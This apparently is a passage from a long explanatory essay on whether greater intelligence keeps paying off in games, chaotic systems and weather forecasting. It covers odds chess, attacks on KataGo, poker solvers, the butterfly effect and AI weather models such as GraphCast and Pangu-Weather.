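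A change to the search also mattered. Leela searches a tree of possible moves and replies, and the more positions it examines, the better the replies it finds for its opponent. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) has the search examine the opponent's replies only briefly. From then on, it picks replies at random, in proportion to how often it examined each one during that brief period. The simulated opponent therefore keeps making the mistakes of a shallow search, while Leela continues to improve its own moves. Joshi compared this method with the ordinary search at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

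| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, results at queen odds peaked and then got worse as Leela searched further, so the developers had been limiting its search. The peak came from a wrong assumption about the opponent, but someone who saw only the middle column could have concluded that returns to further calculation had saturated at around 800 positions. The new search added about 150 Elo against people online.

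Estimates of the ceiling in odds chess have therefore risen considerably in two years. The first bot to give queen odds played at about 1800 on Lichess's rapid scale, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, and a player now needs to be nearly as strong as an international master to break even with its successor in blitz. Blass (2025), who organised the Jerusalem event, says the Leela team expects to beat top humans at rook odds in classical chess one day. But titotal's broader point still holds, since with ten minutes and an extra queen, Benjamin won nearly every game against a far stronger player.

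### Go and its hidden weaknesses

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, usually on a board of 19 by 19 lines. Programmers have solved the game on a 5 by 5 board, where Black can take the whole board. A player who knows how to do this gains nothing from more intelligence. No one is close to solving the game on the full board, although the rules are the same.

Scoring in Go leaves more room for skill than in chess. The player with more points wins, and White usually receives 6½ or 7½ points for moving second, so there are no draws. In a close game, a one-point slip can turn a win into a loss, whereas a small error in chess can still leave a draw. Games often last more than 200 moves, which gives the more accurate player many chances to gain that point. Two perfect players would still finish level over a pair of games if they swapped sides, as in chess.

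In handicap games of Go, the weaker player places two or more extra stones before the game starts. In 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and won. The gap between the best people and the best programs therefore seems to be at least two stones, but how far those programs are from perfect play is unknown. As a player approaches perfection, the handicap they need for an even game against a perfect opponent must shrink towards zero.

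Programs that almost never lose to people can still be far from perfect. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in 2022 and 2023 by training a program to attack KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat it. Its most effective strategy is to let KataGo surround one of its groups with a ring of stones, then surround the ring. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe until it's too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned this strategy and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play.

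KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: this added training, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

A perfect player would win every game with whichever colour has the theoretical win, so it could lose at most half its games if the players alternated colours. A program that loses 97% of its games to an opponent must be making large errors. These errors had not shown up in its ratings because neither people nor other engines had steered games into the positions where they occur.

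### Dice and hidden cards

Backgammon players race pieces around a board according to dice rolls, so the better player often loses a single game. In 1998 Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon played 100 games against Malcolm Davis, one of the best human players, and lost by 8 points in total, which gave Davis a measured edge of 0.08 points a game. A single result typically varies by about 3 points, because some wins count double or triple and players can raise the stakes during a game. Over 100 games, luck alone would commonly shift the total by 30 points either way. Showing that an edge of 0.08 was real would have taken more than 5,000 games.

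Longer matches give skill more chances to affect the result. Under the First Internet Backgammon Server's rating formula, a player rated 400 points above their opponent should win 61% of one-point matches but 91% of 25-point matches.

Poker adds hidden cards. In 2015 four professionals played 80,000 hands of heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player game with unrestricted bets, against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. The professionals won by about 0.09 big blinds a hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Claudico's developers called this a statistical tie because it fell just short of 95% confidence. Two years later, their next program, Libratus, beat four professionals by 0.147 big blinds a hand over 120,000 hands, a result strong enough to rule out luck.

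*Heads-up limit poker is solved* (2017) calls the simpler version, with fixed bet sizes, "essentially weakly solved" by a program named Cepheus. Because players can't see each other's cards, a good strategy has to mix its actions at random, for example by bluffing some of the time, and its value is an average over many hands. Cepheus found its strategy by playing against itself. At each decision it kept a running total of how much better each action would have done, and favoured the actions with the highest totals. Slides from Swarthmore College describe the improvement that made this fast enough, which was to reset negative totals to zero so that an action that starts to do well comes into use at once.

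"Essentially" here means that even an opponent who knew Cepheus's strategy and exploited it perfectly would win less than 0.001 big blinds a hand on average. Michael Bowling, who led the work, imagines such an opponent playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Over those roughly 61 million hands, the opponent could expect to win at most 61,000 big blinds. If a single hand typically varies by 5 big blinds, luck would shift the lifetime total by about 39,000, so the opponent could not be 95% sure of really being ahead. The dealer's advantage, at about 0.1 big blinds a hand, is a hundred times larger and could be detected in about 7,000 hands, because the number of hands needed falls with the square of the edge.

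### Unbeatable play and profitable play

Cepheus's strategy is close to an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can beat an equilibrium strategy on average if the players take turns as dealer. If another strategy could beat it, the opponent would gain by switching, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

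*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain Leela's odds games. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time. Against someone who always plays rock, this wins, ties and loses equally often, for an average gain of zero, while always playing paper would win every round. Even if the opponent plays rock just 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, always playing paper gains an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 wins per round. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round against paper.

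In poker, unlike rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium strategy profits from bad play, since an opponent who folds strong hands loses money to almost anyone. But it doesn't adapt to win more from an opponent's particular weaknesses. In The Dish's *A Computerized Card Shark* (2015), Neil Burch, one of Cepheus's creators, described himself as very bad at poker and said that a professional could possibly win more money from him than Cepheus would.

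Targeting an opponent's weakness also depends on judging the opponent correctly. Leela's odds bots work on the assumption that the human is strong enough to score 50%, so they often accept an early draw by repetition if the opening goes well for the human. In Jerusalem, weaker players took those draws, while stronger ones played on and often lost. Leela's performance rating was 2417 against the titled players but only 2321 against the whole field.

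## Why better measurement buys little extra foresight in chaotic systems

Dice and hidden cards limit skilled players, who can't know everything that will decide the game. Prediction can also fail in a system with simple, known rules, no randomness and no opponent, if a small error in the estimate of its present state grows fast enough.

This is what happens in chaos, which Smith (2003), in *Predictability and Chaos*, defines more exactly. A chaotic system is deterministic, so its present state fixes its whole future, and it stays within a bounded range of states. Infinitesimally small errors grow exponentially on average, over an infinitely long time. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate of this growth. If an initial error δ grows steadily at that rate, then after a time t

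error = δ × e^(λt).

The error doubling time is (ln 2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ.

Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δ × e^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the forecast horizon:

t = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ).

Making instruments a thousand times as precise extends the forecast horizon by (ln 1000)/λ, or about ten doubling times, because the smaller error needs about ten doublings to reach the size at which the old error started. It then grows as the old one did, so the gain is the same whether the old forecast lasted a day or a year. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another ten doubling times. To double the horizon, a forecaster has to square Δ/δ, the ratio of the tolerable error to the initial error. If the initial error is a thousandth of the tolerable error, it must fall to a millionth, and doubling the horizon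 again requires a millionth of a millionth.

These are logarithmic returns, as Heninger and Johnson note, so foresight has a fixed limit only if something stops δ from shrinking.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates the prediction horizon for an idealised pinball table with three round disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between neighbouring disks is 5 cm. The ball moves without friction and bounces perfectly. The player tries to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

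Imagine two launches along parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. The balls hit the curved disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. When they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

L × 2d/R = 5 × 2d/2 = 5d.

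Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five, and N bounces multiply it by at least 5^N. λ is at least ln 5, or about 1.6, per bounce.

If two balls start an atom's width apart (roughly 10⁻¹⁰ metres), the gap between them grows about 244 million times in 12 bounces, to 2.4 cm. If one ball then hits the centre of a disk, the other misses the disk completely. The same formula gives the prediction horizon for larger initial errors.

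| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 11.9 |

The measurement in each row is a thousand times as precise as the one above and adds 4.3 bounces to the horizon. Improving precision a millionfold, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, makes the horizon less than four times as long. The true horizons are probably shorter, because five is the smallest possible growth factor and the calculation assumes that the player launches the ball in exactly the right direction.

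Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out a more precise launch. Under this principle, the more exactly an object's position is fixed, the less exactly its velocity can be. But the limit is much weaker for heavy objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, it would allow an initial error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, enough to predict about 22 bounces. Heat and atomic roughness in the ball and disks would probably spoil the forecast well before the 22nd bounce, so 12 is a reasonable practical estimate, though not a quantum limit. The exact limit on precision also matters little, since shrinking the initial error from the size of an atom to a ten-millionth of that adds only ten bounces.

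The calculation puts a limit on how far ahead anyone can predict the ball, but not on how many points they can score, because skilled players mostly keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table.

### Which errors better reasoning can reduce

Some forecast errors come from poor reasoning. The forecaster may use an inaccurate model, ignore an outside force, round numbers too coarsely or make poor use of the measurements. A more intelligent forecaster could reduce all of these errors with the same data and forecast further ahead, which would be a return to intelligence in the strict sense.

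In *Predictability* (1972), a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz blamed the errors in weather forecasts of the time mainly on incomplete observations of even the large weather patterns, gaps in physical knowledge, and the approximations needed to turn physics into a working calculation. Better reasoning could help with the last two, so there may be many errors it could remove.

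Better instruments, like the camera that films a coin toss, make more accurate forecasts possible by providing new information. With the old instruments, some uncertainty remains for everyone. According to Smith, mathematicians have proved that imprecise observations of a chaotic system always leave several present states possible, even for someone with a perfect model and records of an infinite past. The best possible forecast then projects all of these states forward and weights each by its likelihood. Thermal noise and quantum effects add uncertainty that no instrument can remove.

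Heninger and Johnson base their argument about superintelligence on this remaining uncertainty. Chaos amplifies it until no reasoner can predict the system in detail, and plans that depend on such predictions fail. They conclude that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence. The argument about prediction is sound wherever the amplified errors grow large enough to matter. The step from prediction to planning is weaker, because many plans don't need a detailed long-range forecast. A reply, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do but denies that those limits would stop it from outsmarting humanity.

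Smith also warns against reading a forecast limit directly from the Lyapunov exponent, because the exponent is only an average. Suppose errors in one system double at every step. In another, they halve in nine steps out of ten and grow by a factor of 2¹⁹ (about half a million) in the remaining one. Over ten steps, errors in both systems grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, so the exponents are equal. But in most short forecasts of the second system, errors would shrink.

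In some regions of the three-variable model of chaos that Lorenz published in 1963, all small errors shrink for a while. Weather forecasters look for predictable periods by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) gives 50 as a typical number of forecasts. If the forecasts stay close together, the weather is in a predictable state. A better forecaster can therefore gain by judging more accurately which forecasts to trust, even when the average forecast horizon barely increases.

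### When smaller errors grow faster

The horizon formula applies only if a tiny error grows at the same rate as a somewhat larger one. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that in some fluids, probably including the atmosphere, the tiny error grows faster. A storm contains clouds, clouds contain eddies, and those eddies contain smaller ones that turn over faster. An error about a small eddy soon ruins the forecast for that eddy, then spreads to the larger eddies around it. A more precise measurement confines the initial error to smaller eddies, where it grows faster. Lorenz concluded that two almost identical states would become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

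People use the name "butterfly effect" for two different things. In the ordinary sense, small differences grow exponentially, as in pinball, and a small enough initial error would allow a forecast of any length. In the strict sense, which Palmer calls the "real butterfly effect", errors grow faster the smaller they are, so even shrinking the initial error toward zero cannot extend the forecast beyond a finite time. The name comes from Lorenz's 1972 talk, which asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Palmer points out that the talk was about the strict sense, which Lorenz had described in 1969, although most people now use the name for the ordinary one.

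In the talk, Lorenz estimated that errors in large weather patterns double in about three days, so halving them would extend forecasts by three days if they were the only errors. But errors in the details of individual clouds double within hours and cause noticeable errors in the larger patterns after a day or so. Halving these smaller errors would therefore extend forecasts by only hours. Lorenz considered the claim that small-scale errors cause large-scale ones less firmly established than the growth rates.

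Palmer shows with invented numbers how the gains add up to a finite total. Suppose a computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes, ignores everything smaller than a box, and can forecast storms seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes reveals smaller motions, whose errors double twice as fast, so the horizon grows by only 3½ days. The next halving adds 1¾ days. Even infinitely many halvings give only

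7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide as another takes about 63% as long to turn over, rather than 50%. The sum in brackets is then about 2.7 instead of 2, but still finite.

The horizon can also be calculated from the growth rate. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, measured how errors grow in a simplified computer model of turbulence. Over a wide range of sizes, an error δ in the fluid's velocity grew at a rate of about ε/δ², where ε is the energy per kilogram that the turbulence dissipates each second. The error therefore increases by δ × ε/δ² = ε/δ per second, which means that its square increases at the constant rate 2ε. Apart from a constant factor that depends on how one measures the error, the horizon is

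t = (Δ² − δ²)/(2ε).

If the initial error is a tenth of the tolerable error, the horizon is already 99% of its maximum, so perfect measurement would add only the last 1%. Even a vanishing initial error grows to √(2εt) by any later time t, whereas under ordinary exponential growth the error at time t shrinks to zero along with the initial error. *A Renormalization Group Approach to Spontaneous Stochasticity* (2020) treats this as the fundamental difference between the two effects.

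In real air, the strict effect stops at the scale where viscosity smooths out the tiniest motions. Below that scale, errors again grow exponentially at a fixed rate, so more precision would lengthen the horizon, but only negligibly. Valadão and colleagues estimate that errors at this scale in ordinary wind grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) in roughly a thirty-thousandth of the time the largest eddies take to turn over. Gaining one extra turnover time would mean dividing the initial error by about e^30,000, which thermal noise makes impossible.

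In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) simulated the noise from random molecular motion in a similar model, with conditions like those in the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere. This noise was enough to make even the largest eddies unpredictable within a few turnover times. For eddies wider than about 10 centimetres, the strength of the noise did not affect how long this took. Their formula gives about ten seconds for an eddy one metre across and 17 minutes for one a kilometre across.

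The model has a single velocity variable for each size of eddy instead of simulating the fluid's full motion, which would take far too much computing power for such strong turbulence. Bandak and colleagues leave open whether real fluids behave the same way. *Beyond chaos* (Eyink and Goldenfeld, 2025) discusses the closely related prediction that particles starting at almost the same point in a turbulent flow separate unpredictably, however close they were. Simulations confirm this prediction and experiments support it indirectly, but nobody has yet observed the effect directly in a laboratory flow.

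Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, found evidence of the strict butterfly effect in both idealised simulations and operational weather forecasts. It applies to errors that are small compared with weather systems but still large compared with the motions that viscosity smooths out. They also found that the effect is intermittent and that forecasters can use ensembles to anticipate it. The evidence therefore supports the strict effect well for the errors forecasters actually face, but not as an exact law for infinitely small errors.

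Whether a real butterfly could cause a tornado is a separate dispute. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, say no, because viscosity damps out such a small disturbance. In the simulations by Valadão and colleagues, such a disturbance did shrink at first, often by several orders of magnitude, but then grew exponentially. They conclude that the effect is possible in theory, but that the disturbance may become too faint to distinguish from thermal noise. The answer hardly matters to a forecaster, because thermal noise is present either way.

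### What stays predictable

In chaotic systems, averages and frequencies often remain predictable further ahead than detailed events. Lorenz proposed that tiny disturbances change the order in which tornadoes and other weather events occur, but not how often they occur in the long run. He also thought that a week's average temperature or total rainfall might be predictable further ahead than the weather on each day. In the turbulence model of Bandak and colleagues, individual flows were unpredictable, but the probabilities of different velocities were the same for different kinds of small-scale noise. A more intelligent forecaster might find statistical patterns that people have missed, so greater intelligence can continue to improve statistical forecasts after it has stopped improving detailed ones.

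Lorenz (1975) notes in *Climatic Predictability* that forecasts of averages must eventually fail too, because averaging can't turn an irregular series into a regular one, though they may last longer. For example, yearly averages might be predictable two years ahead, especially if they depend on something that changes slowly, such as sea surface temperature, but not ten years ahead.

Even long-run statistics can depend on the starting state. Lorenz calls a system "intransitive" if it could settle permanently into any of two or more climates. When the starting state is close to the boundary between them, a tiny difference can determine which climate follows, and a forecaster who can't detect that difference can't say which averages will apply.

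An "almost intransitive" system stays in one climate for a long time and then switches to another. Some scientists have suggested that the Earth switches between ice ages and warmer periods in this way. Near-term averages are easier to predict in such a system because the present climate will probably continue, but they are a poor guide to the long run. Someone with records from only one warm period could badly underestimate how often ice sheets advance.

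Heninger and Johnson describe a harder case, in which the probabilities themselves change chaotically and never stabilize. Past frequencies then don't reliably predict future ones, although a few regularities can persist, such as how energy is spread across large and small eddies in a fluid.

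## How far ahead weather can be forecast

Meteorologists have been trying since the 1960s to measure the predictability limit, the lead time beyond which chaos makes a weather forecast no better than the long-run average for the time of year. The figure most often quoted is two weeks.

A forecast usually stops being useful some days earlier. The standard test uses maps of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 kilometres up, because these maps show the large highs and lows that steer the weather. The scorer subtracts the normal value for the date from both the forecast and the outcome, then calculates the correlation between the two sets of departures. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast with no information about the particular day scores about 0. By convention, a forecast is useful if it scores at least 0.6.

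### Where the two-week figure came from

*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (2024) traces the two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues on the feasibility of a worldwide observing system. The report drew on experiments in which researchers ran early computer models of the global atmosphere from slightly different starting states and compared the results. In Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa's model, errors doubled in five days. Charney's group extrapolated from this to a limit of "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer". Many people instead credit the limit to Edward Lorenz, as Judah Cohen, a climatologist at MIT, does in Paul's *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (2026).

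With a doubling time of five days, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks (2.8 doublings). The extrapolation therefore gives two weeks only if the starting error is about a seventh of the size that makes a forecast worthless. If errors always doubled in five days, each halving of the starting error would add five days to the forecast, so the horizon would depend on the quality of the observations and have no fixed limit.

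Other estimates from the period vary widely. In one set of experiments, forecasts lost all skill after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the shape of the initial error. In Joseph Smagorinsky's model, errors grew slowly for 30 days while the simulated winds followed an almost regular cycle, then doubled every six or seven days once the winds became irregular. Smagorinsky later put the limit at three weeks or more.

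Lorenz also measured how fast differences in weather grow without using a model of the atmosphere. He searched weather records for pairs of days with similar weather and tracked how fast the weather diverged afterwards. The records were too short to contain any close pairs, so he extrapolated from larger differences and estimated that small ones double in less than three days. His 1969 model calculation, the origin of the strict butterfly effect, left out friction and the process by which winter storms draw energy from temperature contrasts. Lorenz suggested a limit of perhaps three weeks, but was reluctant to name a maximum because his assumptions were hard to defend.

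*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* compares the two-week figure to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, because both are extrapolations from early results and not laws of physics. The comparison is fair to the 1966 figure, but later experiments with far better models gave a similar number for a stronger reason.

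### What ten times smaller starting errors would gain

In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with the physics-based model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) used for its daily forecasts. The model divides the globe into boxes about 9 kilometres wide. They treated it as if it were the atmosphere, so only errors in the starting state could make a forecast wrong. They ran ten 20-day forecasts from each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016.

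In the first set of runs, the starting states differed by about as much as forecasters' uncertainty about the current weather. After 10 to 12 days, the forecasts for the middle latitudes differed as much as the weather on randomly chosen days. In the second set, the initial differences were a tenth as large, and the forecasts took 14 to 15 days to differ that much.

Northern Europe had a severe cold spell in early January 2016, which the main forecast from 15 days earlier missed. Another forecast started from a state that differed by only a tenth of the usual uncertainty. It predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States, where the weather turned out to be normal or slightly warm.

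ECMWF's real forecasts were useful for about ten days at the time, up from seven days 30 years earlier. A better model alone would probably add little, because even a perfect model would lose all skill within 10 to 12 days given the usual errors in its starting state. Most of the remaining improvement depends on estimating that state more accurately. This partly requires new instruments, but a more intelligent forecaster could also extract more from existing observations.

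Zhang and colleagues estimate that reducing the starting error by 20% would add one day, and that halving it would add two. If every halving added two days, a tenfold reduction, or about 3.3 halvings, would add more than six days. In the experiments it added three to five, so the returns diminish even faster than they would under ordinary exponential growth. An equation describes the growth well:

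dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε).

Here ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum, and the factor (1 − ε) slows the growth as the error approaches that maximum. The term αε gives ordinary exponential growth. β is a constant that represents errors spreading from small motions, such as thunderstorms, into larger ones. While ε is small, an error that starts at zero grows to

(β/α) × (e^(αt) − 1)

by time t. Once αε is much smaller than β, reducing the starting error further hardly delays the forecast's failure. According to the equation, a starting error of one ten-billionth would follow nearly the same curve as the tenfold reduction, and any further improvement would add only hours or minutes.

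Zhang and colleagues calculated that last result from the equation instead of running the model from such a precise state. The equation can't hold down to zero error, because two runs of the same model from identical states never separate. It summarizes the errors they tested well, but for smaller errors it relies on the theory behind the strict butterfly effect.

The limit also depends on the size of the weather feature. It was under three days for features less than 200 kilometres wide, under five days for those less than 400 kilometres wide and under ten days for those less than 1,000 kilometres wide. An American model with 3-kilometre grid boxes produced similar error growth, although the team had the resources for only one pair of ten-day runs.

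Fuqing Zhang told Penn State that he and his colleagues believed they had found the limit for forecasting midlatitude weather, about two weeks. The meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method, partly because real models have errors. Sun (2020), in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, answered that model error is irrelevant to an intrinsic limit, which assumes a perfect model. That is true by definition, but the result applies to the real atmosphere only if errors grow there as they do in the model. Zhang and colleagues accept that better models could change the estimate. They expect finer models to include more small-scale instabilities, which would make the limit slightly shorter than two weeks.

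Similar experiments by other groups gave limits of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of their random errors, which extends forecast skill to about 23 days. Slow, large-scale patterns may stay predictable for even longer.

### What AI models have gained

The newer AI models learn from past weather instead of solving equations from physics. A neural network takes the state of the atmosphere as input and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. It then uses each prediction as the next input. The training data typically cover about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*).

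Neural networks can learn to forecast the weather from existing records, though many scientists doubted this. One estimate put the necessary record at 10³⁰ years. That figure applies to a forecaster who looks up the most similar weather in the past and copies what happened next, much as Lorenz had done with his pairs of days. A neural network instead learns a general rule, and can apply what it learns from a storm in one region to a storm in another. The estimate described a limit on one method, which better reasoning about the same records overcame.

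*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence that AI models forecast the weather up to ten days ahead more accurately than the best physics-based models. The AI models also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Because both kinds of model can start from the same estimate of the present weather, much of the gain in accuracy is a return to intelligence in the strict sense.

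Forecasts have improved within the ten-day range, but they are still not useful two weeks ahead. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that forecasts from Pangu-Weather, Huawei's AI model, were useful for 9.3 days. That is close to the ten days Zhang and colleagues gave for ECMWF's physics-based model, although the tests covered different periods and regions, so they can't be used to rank the two models.

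Gains within the limit can still matter a great deal. Before AI models, forecasts of hurricane paths were gaining almost a day of lead time per decade. According to Zhang and colleagues, five-day forecasts for the Atlantic in 2016 had a smaller average error than two-day forecasts in 1990, an improvement that may have saved billions of dollars.

AI weather models can raise their average scores by forecasting typical days better and still miss the most severe storms. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to studies in which AI models failed to forecast extremes more severe than any in their training data.

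Other AI tools forecast beyond two weeks. Winn's *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out* (October 2026) describes a machine-learning model that corrects errors in existing forecasts. MIT News' *Forget the 10-Day Forecast* calls the model Probabilistic Bias Correction. Sinclair's *MIT Extends Weather Forecasting Window* (2026) reports that the correction model, applied to a leading forecasting model, doubled accuracy at this range and came first in an international competition.

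Paul's article overstates the result by presenting it as a challenge to 50 years of chaos theory. Forecasts beyond two weeks usually give the chance that a week or fortnight will be warmer or wetter than normal, and slow influences such as El Niño help predict these averages. Their accuracy was also low to begin with, so it can double and still leave a lot of uncertainty. The result does show that existing models contained systematic errors that better reasoning could remove.

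### Fitting the starting state to later weather

Vonich and Hakim (2026) challenge the two-week limit more directly in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They looked for starting states from which GraphCast, another Google DeepMind model, would reproduce several weeks of real weather. The small version of GraphCast they used has a grid spacing of one degree (about 110 kilometres at the equator) and was trained on weather from 1979 to 2015. They tested it on weather from 2020.

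The search begins with the reanalysis for a given time and a two-day forecast from it. At every six-hour step, a program compares the forecast with what actually happened and combines the errors into a single number, the loss L. It then works backwards through the neural network to calculate how a small change in each temperature, wind or other value in the starting state x would affect L. Finally, it moves all the values slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

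new x = x − η × ∂L/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks, but here the network stays fixed and only the weather fed into it changes. After up to 100 rounds, the program extends the forecast by three days and repeats the process. Fitting several weeks at once would be much harder, because the effect of a small change becomes very complicated after about five days.

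Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 start times, two for every day of 2020, and fitted each forecast to the next 14 days of weather. At ten days, the mean squared error was 86% smaller on average than in GraphCast's ordinary forecasts, and at least 77% smaller in every case.

They then fitted forecasts from 61 of the start times to 32 days of weather. These forecasts remained useful, with a correlation of at least 0.6, for 27.5 days. A smaller but statistically significant advantage over ordinary forecasts lasted until day 33. Tests showed that the improvement did not come from blurring the maps, which can reduce errors without adding information. Twelve cases with a different reanalysis gave similar results.

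Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses later weather data to find the starting state. A 27.5-day forecast that begins on 1 March, for example, depends on data from the rest of March. The experiment therefore does not measure returns to intelligence alone, because it changes the information available as well as the reasoning. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find such states in real time.

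Two other results suggest that the improvement depends heavily on the later data. The average correction over all 732 cases made physical sense, since it strengthened the large tropical circulation that the reanalysis is known to underestimate. But adding this average correction to every starting state reduced the loss by only 1–2% over 30 days. Almost all the improvement came from corrections specific to each start time, and these had little in common with the corrections for two or three days later.

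The forecasts fitted to 14 days of weather were more accurate than ordinary forecasts on day 14, but the fit used no weather after that day. Their errors then began to grow about as fast as those of ordinary forecasts had grown earlier, and the two sets became equally inaccurate near day 30.

Vonich and Hakim also define the limit unusually, as the lead time beyond which no change to the starting state reduces the error. Zhang and colleagues instead ask how long almost identical states stay similar. A starting state that leads to a good forecast could exist even if no one could distinguish it from a vast number of bad ones.

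GraphCast itself is chaotic. When Vonich and Hakim added random errors to its starting state, the errors shrank at first but then doubled about once a day. At that rate, an error grows about 190 million-fold in 27.5 days. The fitted starting state therefore has to be extremely precise, which is why they needed 64-bit numbers for the longer forecasts. With 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits, fitting more than 14 days brought diminishing returns.

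### Better weather data or a correction for GraphCast

The fitted states may work so well because they are closer to the true state of the atmosphere than the reanalysis was. Or they may contain errors that cancel GraphCast's own, much as aiming to the left helps an archer whose bow shoots to the right.

Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving all 732 fitted states to Pangu-Weather. The fitted states should help any good model if they describe the atmosphere more accurately, but only GraphCast if they correct for its faults. Four days ahead, the fitted states reduced the error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather, and they made some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse.

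The difference overstates how much of the correction is specific to GraphCast. Pangu-Weather starts from one state of the atmosphere instead of two states six hours apart, so it could use only half of each fitted pair. It also takes no vertical winds as input, and the researchers had to convert the data to a finer grid. They still conclude that the fitted states mix real improvements with corrections specific to GraphCast. They had thought otherwise after an earlier study of a single event, the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, where the improvement carried over almost fully to Pangu-Weather, but the larger sample changed their conclusion.

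They also consider whether the search exploits quirks of the neural network, as when tiny changes to an image make a program mistake one object for another. They reply that such attacks try to increase a model's error, while their method reduces it, but this is not very reassuring because an attacker can also reduce the error relative to a chosen wrong answer. Their other replies are stronger. The corrections form coherent physical patterns, and one pair of starting states has to reproduce 128 later states, so the search has far fewer values to adjust than to match.

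Sensitivity to small changes could help the search. In a chaotic model, a tiny adjustment at the start can produce very different weather weeks later. A program given the target may be able to find an adjustment that produces it, even if the real atmosphere's large-scale state on the first day did not determine the weather a month later.

### Models that can predict the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about what we can learn from AI models. They trained a network to predict yesterday's weather from today's. Its predictions were useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a forward version.

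Running the weather backwards should be practically impossible. Friction and mixing smooth out differences in the atmosphere, so running the equations backwards makes small errors grow rapidly, just as a slight mistake about a cup of milky coffee would ruin any attempt to work out where the milk went in. Physics-based simulations do fail this way. The AI model's success at running backwards implies that it learned a smoother and more reversible version of the weather.

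The team also tested how the models respond to smaller and smaller starting errors. In physics-based models, the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, as expected from the strict butterfly effect. In the AI models, errors grew exponentially at the same rate whatever their size, so these models were chaotic in the ordinary sense but did not reproduce the strict effect.

To find the cause, the researchers used a set of equations by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables that represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones that represent small motions. They trained 12 networks of the same design on different amounts of detail. One was trained on only the slow variables, at every tenth time step. It made good forecasts, could predict the past and lacked the strict butterfly effect. Another was trained on all the variables at every step. Its errors grew rapidly, starting at small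 scales, its backward predictions diverged, and its forecasts of the large scales were about seven times worse.

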